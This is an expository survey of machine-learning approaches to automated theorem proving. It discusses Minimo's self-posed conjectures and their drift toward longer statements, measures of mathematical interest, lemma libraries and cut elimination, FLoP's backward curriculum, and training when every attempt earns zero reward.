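An agent that has only axioms needs some reward for choosing one statement over another. The simplest is a reward for reaching anything new. This works for learning a maze but not for mathematics, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), because only some new results are interesting. An agent could earn this reward forever by proving 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on.

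Poesia and colleagues instead aim for conjectures that the prover can prove within its search budget, but only with difficulty. The search times out on conjectures that are false or much too hard. If a conjecture is too easy, the policy already gives the right steps a high probability, so training on the proof changes little. The suitable conjectures change as the prover improves, because training makes hard ones easy.

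Agents that pose their own theorems resemble AMIGO, an earlier agent that set itself challenging destinations in a simple grid world. Valid goals are harder to generate in mathematics, because most strings of symbols are not mathematical statements, whereas any point on a grid is a valid destination.

### Writing statements with an untrained network

Minimo uses a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It has about 8.45 million parameters, starts with random weights and reads text one character at a time. Depending on the prompt, it writes a conjecture of a requested difficulty, rates possible next steps in a proof, or estimates whether a proof attempt will succeed.

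An untrained network would write gibberish on its own, so a separate program works out at each step which continuations could still lead to a well-formed statement, and the network chooses among those. The program uses types, which record what kind of object each expression is. In arithmetic, 0 is a number, s turns a number into the next one, and the equality sign turns two numbers into a proposition. If the network starts with an equality, it has to supply two numbers. It could choose s for the first, which needs a number inside it, then fill that place with 0 and choose 0 again for the second number, giving s(0) = 0.

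That statement is well formed but false. The method guarantees only that the prover can attempt any statement the network generates. Expressions can also nest indefinitely, so Minimo abandons a statement after 150 tokens, which happens in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Scoring the difficulty of a proof

The prover attempts each conjecture with Monte Carlo tree search in Peano. Since Peano lists the legal actions, the network only has to rate them. Some actions work forwards, deriving a new fact from known ones, such as A from "A and B". Others, such as induction, work backwards by changing the goal.

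Minimo applies hindsight relabelling to the facts that its forward actions derived. It removes the steps that weren't needed to derive each fact. It keeps only new statements, because trivial facts such as 0 = 0 would otherwise dominate the data. One search can yield hundreds of new true statements. Minimo trains both the conjecturer and the prover on them, so the network has examples of true statements to learn from even when it has proved few of its own conjectures.

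Minimo measures the difficulty of a proved statement by the log-probability of its proof under the current policy:

log P(proof) = log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + … + log π(aₙ|sₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the steps of the proof and s₁ to sₙ are the states where the prover took them. With natural logarithms, a proof with three steps of probability 0.9 scores −0.3, and one with steps of probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 scores −4.6. Lower scores mean harder proofs and are associated with longer searches. Minimo can also calculate the score for relabelled statements without running another search.

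After each batch, Minimo labels the 10% of statements with the least likely proofs "hard", the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial", and the rest "easy". It trains the network to generate statements that match a given label, then prompts it for hard ones.

These labels are relative, so even a batch of very easy statements has a hardest tenth. The score also falls with each step the policy is unsure of. A proof with four steps of probability 0.5 scores −2.8, while one with nine such steps scores −6.2. A conjecturer can therefore make its statements "harder" just by requiring more steps of a familiar kind.

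### What five rounds of training achieved

Poesia and colleagues trained separate agents on propositional logic, arithmetic and groups. Their group axioms include commutativity, so the last domain covers only abelian groups. Each agent trained for five iterations, with 200 conjectures per iteration and 1,000 search expansions per conjecture. A run took 8 to 16 hours on one GPU, and they repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

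The conjectures became harder by the system's own measure. The initial policy, which chose almost at random, assigned a lower probability to the proofs in each new batch than to those in the previous one. The prover also improved. Later policies generally assigned these proofs a higher probability than earlier policies did, even for statements they had not trained on, although the gains shrank in the last iterations.

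Without hindsight relabelling, the conjecturer collapsed to easy statements in all three domains. The agent proved only 20 to 40 of the first 200 conjectures, so about two to four would have been labelled "hard". That left the conjecturer with very few examples of the kind of statement it was meant to produce.

In arithmetic without relabelling, the share of conjectures proved rose sharply because the conjecturer had collapsed into adding unnecessary assumptions to trivial conclusions, often 0 = 0. With relabelling, the share fell after the third iteration, but the agent kept improving on problems written by people. An agent's solve rate on its own problems is therefore a poor measure of what it has learned.

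The tests on human-written problems allowed 2,000 expansions each. They used theorems from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and ten levels of the Natural Number Game that need no earlier lemmas. Poesia and colleagues report 35 Kleene theorems, but their appendix lists 30, one of them twice. Some problems are very easy, such as showing that xy + z equals itself.

Success rates on both sets rose during training. The agent proved four of Kleene's theorems, including the transitivity of "if and only if", only after the last iteration. In arithmetic, only the final agent proved that s(n) + m = s(n + m) for all n and m. This requires induction on m, and the agent proved the inductive case in 12 steps, compared with 7 in a human-written version.

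Minimo ran for only five iterations, too few to show whether it would eventually stop solving new human-written problems. The kind of statement it had learned to pose is a clearer sign of a limit.

### How "harder" came to mean "longer"

The proofs of Minimo's own conjectures grew in every domain. The table leaves out statements that came from relabelling.

| Domain | Average steps, first iteration | Average steps, last iteration | Longest proof, first iteration | Longest proof, last iteration |
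|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Early conjectures about groups included e = e, where e is the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged when multiplied with them. In the last iteration, the conjecture with the longest proof was this one:

For every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

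Multiplying by e changes nothing, so the left side is e and the right side is (g⁻¹)², which equals e by assumption. The statement is hardly more informative than e = e. Its proof took nine steps because the prover had to deal with the layers of notation one by one.

Poesia and colleagues say that their agent, Minimo, found harder conjectures mostly by making the statements longer and more complicated. Minimo cannot introduce definitions or reuse theorems as lemmas, so it cannot state a deep result briefly. The conjecture about g also meets all the system's criteria, since it is true, provable and unlikely to be proved quickly, so better optimisation of the same objective would not remove such statements.

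It is less clear how much Minimo's unnatural statements harm the prover. Minimo trained on them and still improved on Kleene's theorems, perhaps because simple textbook theorems also require a lot of routine manipulation. The experiments did not compare these statements with equally difficult but more natural practice problems.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe the same drift towards artificially complex theorems in systems built on large language models. They represent theorems as a graph and prove that, under certain assumptions about the prover, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even if the conjecturer moves at random through a well-connected graph. Such growth is therefore no evidence that the conjecturer chooses interesting theorems. To counter this drift, they propose choosing training theorems that are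 less similar to their neighbours in the graph.

### Earlier ideas about what to look for

Researchers were trying to write programs that could judge which mathematics is interesting long before Minimo. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician (AM), which invented concepts by modifying short programs. It arrived at prime numbers and at the conjecture that every whole number above 1 has a unique prime factorisation. AM did not try to prove its conjectures, but judged them by examples and by hand-written rules. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 of these rules, so much of AM's standard for what was interesting came from Lenat. He later conceded that any system that generated enough short programs of this kind would produce some that an observer could interpret as sophisticated mathematics.

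In *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, McAllester (2020) proposed a goal drawn from mathematics itself. A mathematical counterpart of AlphaZero would try to classify the instances of a concept up to isomorphism, which means listing them while counting those with the same structure as one. Two finite sets have the same structure if their elements can be paired off, so classifying finite sets leads to the natural numbers. This goal gives an agent a reason to invent numbers, unlike a reward for difficulty, and adding redundant symbols to a statement would not help the agent achieve it. The paper develops the logical foundations for such a game but does not train an agent to play it.

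### Learning a measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues let a program learn which concepts to develop. In their environment, FERMAT, an agent can create definitions as well as conjectures, and a conventional prover checks the conjectures. A language model writes small programs that score how interesting each concept is, and an evolutionary search keeps the programs that lead the agent to the most entries on a hidden list of human mathematics. The list has 180 entries for number theory and 67 for a finite field with 27 elements.

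The table shows the average number of entries found in 60-second runs. The hand-made measures come from HR, a theory-formation program from 2000. FunSearch is an existing evolutionary method. EvoAbstract, the group's extension of it, also saves useful pieces of programs for reuse.

| What guides the search | Number theory from 0, successor and equality | Number theory from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
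|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty measure | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's comprehensibility measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Measures evolved by FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Measures evolved by EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Comprehensibility, the best hand-made measure, favours concepts that take few steps to construct, which is nearly the opposite of what Minimo ended up doing. Novelty did no better than chance in two of the three settings, but this is weak evidence against it because the formula Tsoukalas and colleagues print gives higher scores to concepts that share their examples with many others.

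The evolved measures did much better, but they don't solve the problem for an agent that has only axioms, because their reward came from a human list. EvoAbstract improved early and then levelled off in two settings, because the saved pieces made it hard for the language model to write anything different. The agent also had too many possible next steps, unlike a prover that runs out of solvable problems. Discovering prime numbers should have opened up more of number theory, but by then the agent had accumulated so many other concepts that it rarely found the useful next step.

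Trying to prove conjectures can also help a system select concepts. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, gave their system data on surfaces built from triangles, along with some linear algebra, and tasked it with rediscovering the idea behind Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a surface to its holes. The system used Betti numbers, which count holes of different dimensions, significantly more often when it favoured conjectures it could prove. This supports the "provable" half of Minimo's criterion. Unlike Minimo, which had only symbols to work with, this system could also make conjectures about the data it was given.

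### What mathematicians single out

Compression is one candidate for a better measure. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that human mathematics is the small part of formal mathematics that definitions and lemmas can shorten greatly. They examined Lean's library mathlib, in which later entries build on many layers of earlier ones. As written, a typical entry is about 50 to 120 tokens long at almost any depth. When all the references are expanded, the length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

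By this standard, a theorem is interesting if its statement is short but its proof is very long. Minimo's conjecture about g fails the test because the statement grew along with the proof. But a theorem with a short statement and a long proof can still be uninteresting. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of theorems stating that some complicated combination of "and", "or" and "not" can never be true. These are easy to state, and typical ones probably need exponentially long proofs, but proving them amounts to checking cases. The group therefore also considers how much definitions shorten a statement and how much other valuable mathematics depends on the statement. They have not yet trained an agent with these measures.

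Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested several measures of interestingness against mathematicians' choices. Mathlib's contributors list the main results of each file, and Gangloff checked how often each measure ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Measure | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
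| How much later proofs use the theorem | 58.1% |
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 68.5% |
| Height of the chain of earlier results below the theorem | 72.5% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 75.9% |
| All features available once the theorem has a proof | 78.3% |
| Those features and the language model's rating | 81.3% |

The combination did better than any single measure. The features with a positive influence include a proof that is long relative to its statement, a deep chain of earlier results, and material from several subfields. Minimo could have calculated the first, but it starts every proof from the axioms, so it has no chain of earlier results to measure.

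The combined score was much worse at telling a theorem from its close variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. Using only features that did not reveal the answer through the surrounding text, it picked the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice. This small advantage did not carry over to kinds of variant that were absent from its training data. That is a serious weakness for guiding a conjecturer, which can produce endless variants of any theorem it already has.

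### Usefulness to the prover

A theorem may help a prover even if no mathematician would find it notable. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* describes UseFor, which adds a test of usefulness to Minimo's loop. The test measures whether later proofs reuse a theorem and whether having it makes other proofs more likely under the policy. According to Ota and colleagues, UseFor's evaluation relied on a language model to judge whether the theorems looked useful, which leaves open whether they would help another prover.

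Gangloff found that, once the other features were known, a theorem's later use added almost nothing to predictions of whether people single it out. For definitions, later use was the better guide. This doesn't count against UseFor as a training method, since a dull theorem used in many proofs can still save the prover a lot of work.

Ota and colleagues tested usefulness more directly. Their propositional-logic agent selects theorems from its own discoveries in two stages. It first discards any theorem that is a special case of another, such as (A → B) → (A → B) when it has already found A → A. It then prefers theorems it has proved before but has trouble proving again. After m successes in n attempts at a theorem, it estimates the success rate as (m + 1)/(n + 2). One failed attempt gives 0.33 and ten failed attempts give 0.08, so the agent doesn't treat a theorem as hard after a single failure.

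The second stage again measures difficulty, but the first removes some of the padding. Applied to Minimo's conjecture, the first stage would replace (g⁻¹)² with a plain variable if the agent had found the more general statement, but it would not remove the repeated multiplications by e.

The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of the 30 Kleene problems. GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, proved about 23% of those problems in the same axiom system at its highest reasoning setting. Ota and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the 38 theorems their agent had selected, and its success rate rose. Some of the theorems it used are familiar, such as ¬A → (A → B), which means that anything follows from a contradiction. Others look as contrived as Minimo's, including (¬A → ¬(B → (C → B))) → A, which GPT-5 used in a proof it had failed to find without the selected theorems.

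## Why long proofs are out of reach, and what lemmas change

If a prover picks the right step with probability q each time, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt, the prover completes a d-step proof with probability q^d. With q = 0.5, that is about 1 in 1,000 for a 10-step proof and about 1 in 10¹² for a 40-step proof. With q = 0.9, the 40-step proof becomes feasible, at about 1 in 68, but a 200-step proof is still infeasible.

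| Chance of the right step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1.5% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% | 13% |

With N attempts, such a prover can expect to find proofs of up to about ln N / ln(1/q) steps, where q is its chance of getting each step right. A million attempts are enough for about 20 steps at q = 0.5 and 131 steps at q = 0.9. Ten times as many attempts add only about 3 steps in the first case and 22 in the second. This would be enough to produce a learning curve that rises and then flattens, because the prover quickly finds the shorter proofs as its guidance improves, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with proof length.

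The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it ignores that a search can back out of a wrong step and that a theorem may have many proofs. Some steps are routine while others need an idea, so a 40-step proof with one hard step may be easier to find than a 10-step proof with five. Mistakes are also correlated, because a prover that has learned to handle one kind of step will usually get all steps of that kind right. In a repetitive proof, this can matter more than the length.

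Part of the argument holds without assuming independence. In *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) study a prover that learns by imitating a teacher's successful proofs. Under their assumptions, it proves new theorems with probability at least 1 − L·ε, where L is the average number of steps in the teacher's proofs and ε is a per-step error rate that covers both hard-to-predict steps and the learner's own ranking mistakes. With ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees a 60% success rate when the teacher's proofs average 40 steps, and nothing when they average 100. The bound is a minimum, so the prover may do much better.

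### Lemmas and the cut rule

A lemma is a result that one proves in order to use it in another proof. Logicians describe this with the *cut rule*, which Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, states as follows:

From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, conclude Γ, Δ ⊢ C.

If the assumptions Γ prove A, and the assumptions Δ together with A prove C, then Γ and Δ together prove C. The lemma A does not appear in the conclusion.

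Suppose that a property passes from every number x to x + 1, and a prover must show that it passes from x to x + 1,024. A direct proof takes 1,024 steps. But two steps show that the property passes from x to x + 2, and using that lemma twice shows that it passes from x to x + 4. Ten rounds of doubling reach x + 1,024 in 20 steps. With q = 0.99, the prover has an 82% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row, and about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting 1,024 right.

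Lemmas can help even if the proof uses each of them only once. At q = 0.5, a 40-step proof takes about a trillion attempts on average. If the prover has the statements of three intermediate results that divide the proof into four parts of 10 steps, each part takes about 1,000 attempts, and the whole proof about 4,000. The proof checker confirms each part separately, so a failed attempt at one part doesn't undo the others.

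It is hard to know which intermediate results to aim for, because A can be any formula. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in the standard calculi for first-order logic can be turned into one that doesn't use the cut rule. Up to substitutions for variables, a cut-free proof contains only parts of the formulas in the statement being proved. This suits automatic search, because the prover never has to invent a formula. The connection tableaux that rlCoP builds are cut-free in this sense.

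Removing cuts lengthens proofs because the proof of each lemma must be copied into every place that uses it. If lemmas depend on other lemmas, the copies multiply. Results by Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov, which Aryal cites, show that some families of theorems have short proofs with cuts, but cut-free proofs that grow like a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). The tower gets higher from one theorem to the next, so no fixed number of exponentials can bound the increase. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five is a number with 19,729 digits.

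These are worst cases. Aryal classes 74% of the cuts in mathlib's proofs as linear, meaning the proof uses the intermediate result only once, so removing them would not copy anything. Most of the possible saving comes from the remaining cuts.

### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos gave a concrete example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a function f on the positive whole numbers with three rules:

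- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

Two further premises state that 1 has a property D, and that if x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion, that f(5, 5) has D, is plainly true, since one can count up to f(5, 5) from 1. But f grows extremely fast: f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, and f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), Boolos showed that the shortest cut-free first-order proof has on the order of f(5, 5) steps, which is more than anyone could physically write down.

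Boolos also gave a short proof in second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties. Call a number *reachable* if it has every property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. By induction, f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5). Every reachable number has property D, so f(5, 5) has it too.

The example therefore combines the advantages of lemmas and of a richer language to state them in. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* points out that allowing cuts in first-order logic wouldn't be enough, because the necessary lemma quantifies over properties and cannot be expressed there.

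Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested whether automatic provers for higher-order logic could find the short proof. Once people had supplied suitable shorthand notations, the provers found it and discovered the necessary lemmas themselves. The notations helped considerably, since a well-chosen abbreviation such as "reachable" contains much of the idea. This result suggests that inventing lemmas becomes much easier once the right concepts are available.

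### What repeated lemmas do to learning

Sonoda and colleagues compare two learners to study how lemmas affect the amount of training data a prover needs. Both learners see the same proofs, with every lemma copied out in full wherever it is used. The "flat" learner treats each copy as a new series of decisions. The "hierarchical" learner reconstructs the shared structure, proves each lemma once and stores the result. If copying out the lemmas makes proofs exponentially longer, the number of training proofs guaranteed to be enough is also exponentially larger for the flat learner.

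This compares sufficient amounts, not necessary ones. Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge that a flat learner could avoid the penalty by recognising that the copies are the same problem. The hierarchical learner can also fail in a new way, because it must first predict a useful arrangement of lemmas. A related paper, *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026), treats retrieval from an existing library as another way to shorten a proof's effective length.

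### FLoP and the backward curriculum

One way to deal with length is to train the prover to carry out long, repetitive proofs without lemmas. Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues built FLoP for this purpose in *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (2019). It uses the same kind of connection tableaux as rlCoP but no tree search. The policy picks one step after another until it finishes the proof or runs out of time, and only a finished proof earns a reward.

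FLoP overcomes the lack of early rewards with a backward curriculum. It first carries out the first eight steps of a nine-step proof and lets the policy choose the last. When the policy succeeds often enough, FLoP starts it two steps from the end, then three, until it can do the whole proof. Starting one step from the end raises the initial chance of success at q = 0.5 from 1 in 512 to 1 in 2. The policy can finish the proof differently from the original.

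The starting proof can come from the experimenters or from FLoP's own exploration. If it comes from exploration, the curriculum can begin only after the policy has found a complete proof unaided, so this approach is limited to theorems with a short proof.

Zombori and colleagues tested FLoP on Robinson arithmetic, a simple theory of addition and multiplication. It writes the number 3 as s(s(s(0))), so proofs become long very quickly. The equation ((8 + 5) · 8) · 5 = 520 takes more than 16,000 steps. The final version of *Towards Finding Longer Proofs*, from 2021, reports these results:

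| Example of a test problem | FLoP's training | Solved by FLoP | Average length of FLoP's proofs | Solved by rlCoP | Solved by Vampire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 · 12 = 60 | 1 · 1 = 1 | 100% | 367 | 86% | 60% |
| ((3 + 4) · 2) + 6 = 20 | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 | 99% | 2,082 | 74% | 40% |
| ((3 + 4) · 2) + 6 = ((1 + 1) · 5) · 2 | Two harder equations, with proofs supplied | 67% | 1,864 | 41% | 34% |

FLoP had 100 attempts at each problem. One configuration of E solved every problem in the table, because it found an ordering that let it calculate both sides of each equation by rewriting, without search. With the equality sign renamed so that E could not use its built-in rules, it solved between 22% and 54% of the problems.

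These lengths show that the independence assumption can be far from true. If the steps were independent, even a 50% chance of completing a 2,082-step proof would require q to be about 0.9997. But the proofs repeat a small number of patterns, so FLoP didn't have to learn 2,082 separate decisions, and proof length in these problems is a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

Tree search made FLoP's results worse here. After training on all the problems in the first two sets, FLoP solved 100% of the first set and 99% of the second by always taking its highest-rated step. With Monte Carlo tree search, it solved only 61% and 31%, because the search could not go deep enough.

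### Where FLoP failed

On the third problem set, which has calculations on both sides of the equation, FLoP did worse with the curriculum than without it. In the 2019 experiments, it practised on 810 equations that used only the numbers 0 and 1, without any supplied proofs. It then solved 3% of the test problems with the curriculum, compared with 47% when it learned from exploration alone. On the second problem set, the curriculum had raised the result from 46% to 75%.

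Zombori and colleagues inspected the proofs and found that FLoP failed on larger problems because the curriculum had made it better at finding and learning shortcuts. For example, one can prove (1 + 1) + (2 · 2) = (0 + 2) + 4 by calculating both sides, or by showing that 1 + 1 = 0 + 2 and 2 · 2 = 4. The second proof is shorter, but this method works only when the parts happen to match. As FLoP learned such shortcuts, it improved on its training problems but lost the general method of calculating both sides.

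In the later version, the group trained FLoP on harder equations, where shortcuts were less likely to work. Its best success rate on this set, 67%, depended on two proofs that it was given and had not found itself, one of 113 steps and one of 108. With only the 113-step proof, the rate was 32%.

FLoP was also much weaker when the proofs had less in common. On two collections of problems about logical calculi, whose harder proofs build on the easier ones but do not repeat one pattern, FLoP solved 19% and 27% without search. plCoP solved 47% and 61% with tree search, but only 5% of each collection without it. The backward curriculum helped little here, raising the share of proofs found during training from 23% to 24% on one collection and from 45% to 51% on the other.

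### Turning theorems into new actions

FLoP never stores a result such as 8 + 5 = 13 for later use. A prover could instead keep useful theorems and apply each one in a single step. Human-written formal proofs in HOL Light contain millions of small intermediate statements, very few of which have names. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) added the most promising ones to the pool of available premises and used a learned relevance filter, which together made automatic provers significantly stronger. Those lemmas came from human proofs, whereas an agent that starts from axioms has to find its own.

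The propositional-logic agent of Ota and colleagues does this. Its four initial actions operate on a stack of formulas. Modus ponens takes the top formula, which must have the form X → Y, and the one below it, which must match X, and replaces both with Y. The agent substitutes for variables where this is needed to make them match. The five-action proof of A → A looks like this:

| Action | Stack afterwards, with the top formula last |
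|---|---|
| Push axiom 1 | A → (B → A) |
| Push axiom 1 | Two copies of axiom 1 |
| Push axiom 2 | Two copies of axiom 1, then (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) |
| Modus ponens | Axiom 1, then (A → B) → (A → A) |
| Modus ponens | A → A |

Whenever the stack contains exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem and the actions so far are its proof, which makes hindsight relabelling straightforward. The agent starts with random actions and stores every theorem it reaches. In later episodes it picks a stored theorem at random as its goal. Any theorem it reaches instead becomes a training example and a possible future goal. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it learns which actions lead to which theorem.

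An episode lasts at most seven actions. Without lemmas, this allows four axioms and three uses of modus ponens, so no amount of training would let the agent find a longer proof. After 25 rounds of practice, the agent therefore adds some of the theorems it has proved to its list of actions as lemmas. It discards special cases of other theorems and chooses the ones it proves least reliably, since using these in a single action saves the most work. A new network then starts training with the longer list.

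Ota and colleagues ran six such generations, adding 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems. They chose how many to add, so the falling numbers don't mean that the agent had run out of candidates. With lemmas, an agent that makes only seven choices can produce a much longer proof. A seven-action proof in the second generation can use four lemmas that each took seven actions, which comes to 31 actions when written out in full. The maximum rises to 127 in the third generation and 8,191 in the sixth.

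The number of discovered theorems kept rising over the generations, but this is a weak measure of progress because almost any sequence of legal moves in the system proves something. The textbook problems from Kleene are a better test, and the agent failed to prove 21 of the 30.

The 38 promoted theorems helped both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With them in its prompt, GPT-5 proved, for example, that A → B and B → C together give A → C, which it had previously failed to prove in this system. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so a difference of one or two problems could be due to chance. Ota and colleagues compared prompts with and without their library, but not with 38 theorems chosen in some other way, so the result is better evidence that the lemmas are useful than that the selection rule is a good one.

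Ota and colleagues mention two related approaches. In one, from 2022, Laurent and Platzer built a system that learned to refine its strategy for finding loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. Verifying a program often requires inventing such a statement, much as a long proof requires inventing a lemma. But an invariant belongs to a particular loop, so finding one does not build a library for later proofs.

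UseFor, the extension of Minimo in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (2025), is closer, and it covers arithmetic and groups as well as propositional logic. It measures a theorem's usefulness directly from other proofs, while Ota and colleagues use difficulty as a proxy, though a theorem can be hard to prove again but useless for anything else.

### The price of a larger library

Each theorem added as an action gives the agent one more option at every later step. Ota and colleagues' agent began with 4 actions and had 42 in its last generation, which raised the number of possible seven-action sequences, including illegal ones, from 16,384 to about 230 billion. With 204,800 episodes per generation, the agent could try every sequence twelve times in the first generation but fewer than one in a million sequences in the last.

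Whether a lemma is worth the extra choice it adds at each step depends on the proof. Suppose an agent chooses at random and adds 20 lemmas to its 4 actions. A proof that took 31 actions and now takes 7 becomes about a billion times more likely. But a seven-action proof that needs none of the lemmas becomes 280,000 times less likely, because the agent now chooses each step from 24 actions instead of 4. A trained policy can learn to ignore irrelevant lemmas, which reduces this penalty, but it then has the same premise selection problem as provers with large human libraries. The same trade-off arises in work on the Andrews–Curtis problem in group theory, where researchers have added "supermoves", fixed sequences of moves, as single actions.

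One remedy is to remove lemmas as well as add them, which Ota and colleagues' agent never does. In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose general lemmas from the intermediate results of earlier proofs. When the library is full, their system drops the lemmas it has used least, which keeps the total below 100. They also report that a later analysis of LEGO-Prover, an earlier language-model system with a growing lemma library, found no clear evidence that the system reused its lemmas effectively or that they improved its results with the same amount of computation.

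Recent AI-written proofs show a similar weakness on a larger scale. Proofs can be made smaller by proving each repeated piece only once. Aryal measured how much of this possible saving was achieved in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal mathematics and in mathlib. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of it, and mathlib's achieved 73%. Stating more lemmas would not necessarily close the gap, since intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

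## What happens when no attempt succeeds

Lemmas and larger actions let a prover find longer proofs, but there are always theorems it fails to prove in every attempt. If the reward is 1 for a proof and 0 for anything else, every attempt at such a theorem earns 0, and the update rule leaves the prover unchanged.

### The gradient of an unsolved problem

REINFORCE, the method behind TacticZero, averages over N attempts τᵢ, each with a probability P(τᵢ) and a total reward R(τᵢ):

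∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ R(τᵢ) · ∇log P(τᵢ)

If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so the policy gradient estimate is 0 and the weights don't change. Methods for training language models often subtract the average reward of all attempts at the same problem, but this doesn't help because that average is also 0. Expert iteration can't learn from these attempts either, since there is no proof to imitate.

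More attempts help only if one of them succeeds. If the policy solves the problem with probability p, the exact gradient is p times the average of ∇log P over the successful attempts, so it shrinks as p does. For the 40-step proof with even odds at each step, p is about one in a trillion, so a million attempts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including a success.

Penalizing every failure equally changes the policy but doesn't help it find a proof. Suppose a policy gives four tactics the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every attempt earns −1. If the agent tries the most likely tactic, the update lowers that tactic's score by 0.3 times the learning rate and raises each of the others by 0.1 times the learning rate, whether or not they are any good. If it tries an unlikely tactic, that tactic's score falls by 0.9 times the learning rate and the most likely tactic's rises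 by 0.7 times, so the failure makes the most likely tactic even more likely. On average, these changes cancel out. The most likely tactic's average change is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and the same holds for the other three. In general, the average of ∇log P over a policy's own attempts is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. Each penalty therefore pushes the policy away from whatever it happened to try, in a direction that is random with respect to the solution.

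### Starting from zero on a graph search task

Researchers have proposed several remedies for rare rewards. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested some of them on a task whose difficulty they could control. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, where several branches lead out from a centre, and had to write down the path from the centre to a given end point. In the hard version, with ten branches and ten nodes per path, the model never found a correct path.

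Ordinary training with a binary reward got nowhere, as expected. The other three methods failed too:

- VinePPO assigns credit to single steps. It lets the model continue several times from before a step and from after it, and credits the step with the change in success rate. Since none of the continuations succeeded, every step received a credit of 0.
- Rewarding Progress works similarly, but a different model does the continuing.
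- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage it to vary its answers.

All of them learned an easier version with three branches and paths of three nodes, which the untrained model already solved about 20% of the time. Faulty implementations are therefore an unlikely explanation.

The failure of Rewarding Progress is the most instructive because Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied the signal it lacked. They trained two helper models that could solve the hard task about 65% and 85% of the time, and used them to judge the steps. The steps then received non-zero credit at least about half the time, but the model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model being trained. A step that a capable helper can build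 on may not help a model that can't continue from it.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed much like the penalty example. When failure is almost certain, the method gives failed answers very large negative weights, and the resulting updates also made the model repeat characters. A stronger limit on how far the model could move from its starting point stopped the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

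Adding easier problems worked without any change to the learning algorithm, but only if they were of the right kind.

| Easier graphs mixed in with the hard ones | What the model learned from them | Hard task solved? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 branches, paths of 5 nodes | To explore only two branches | No |
| 5 branches, paths of 2 nodes | To look up the answer in the list, without backtracking | No |
| 5 branches, paths of 5 nodes | To search a branch and try another | Yes |
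| All three kinds | To solve every kind in the mixture | Yes |

With the two mixtures that failed, the model still succeeded often, and its training reward settled at about 0.5 because it solved the easy half. It had learned methods that worked on the easy graphs but not the hard ones, much as FLoP had learned shortcuts on small equations. It is hard to know in advance which easier problems will produce methods that transfer to harder ones, and Prakash and Buvanesh advise including everything available.

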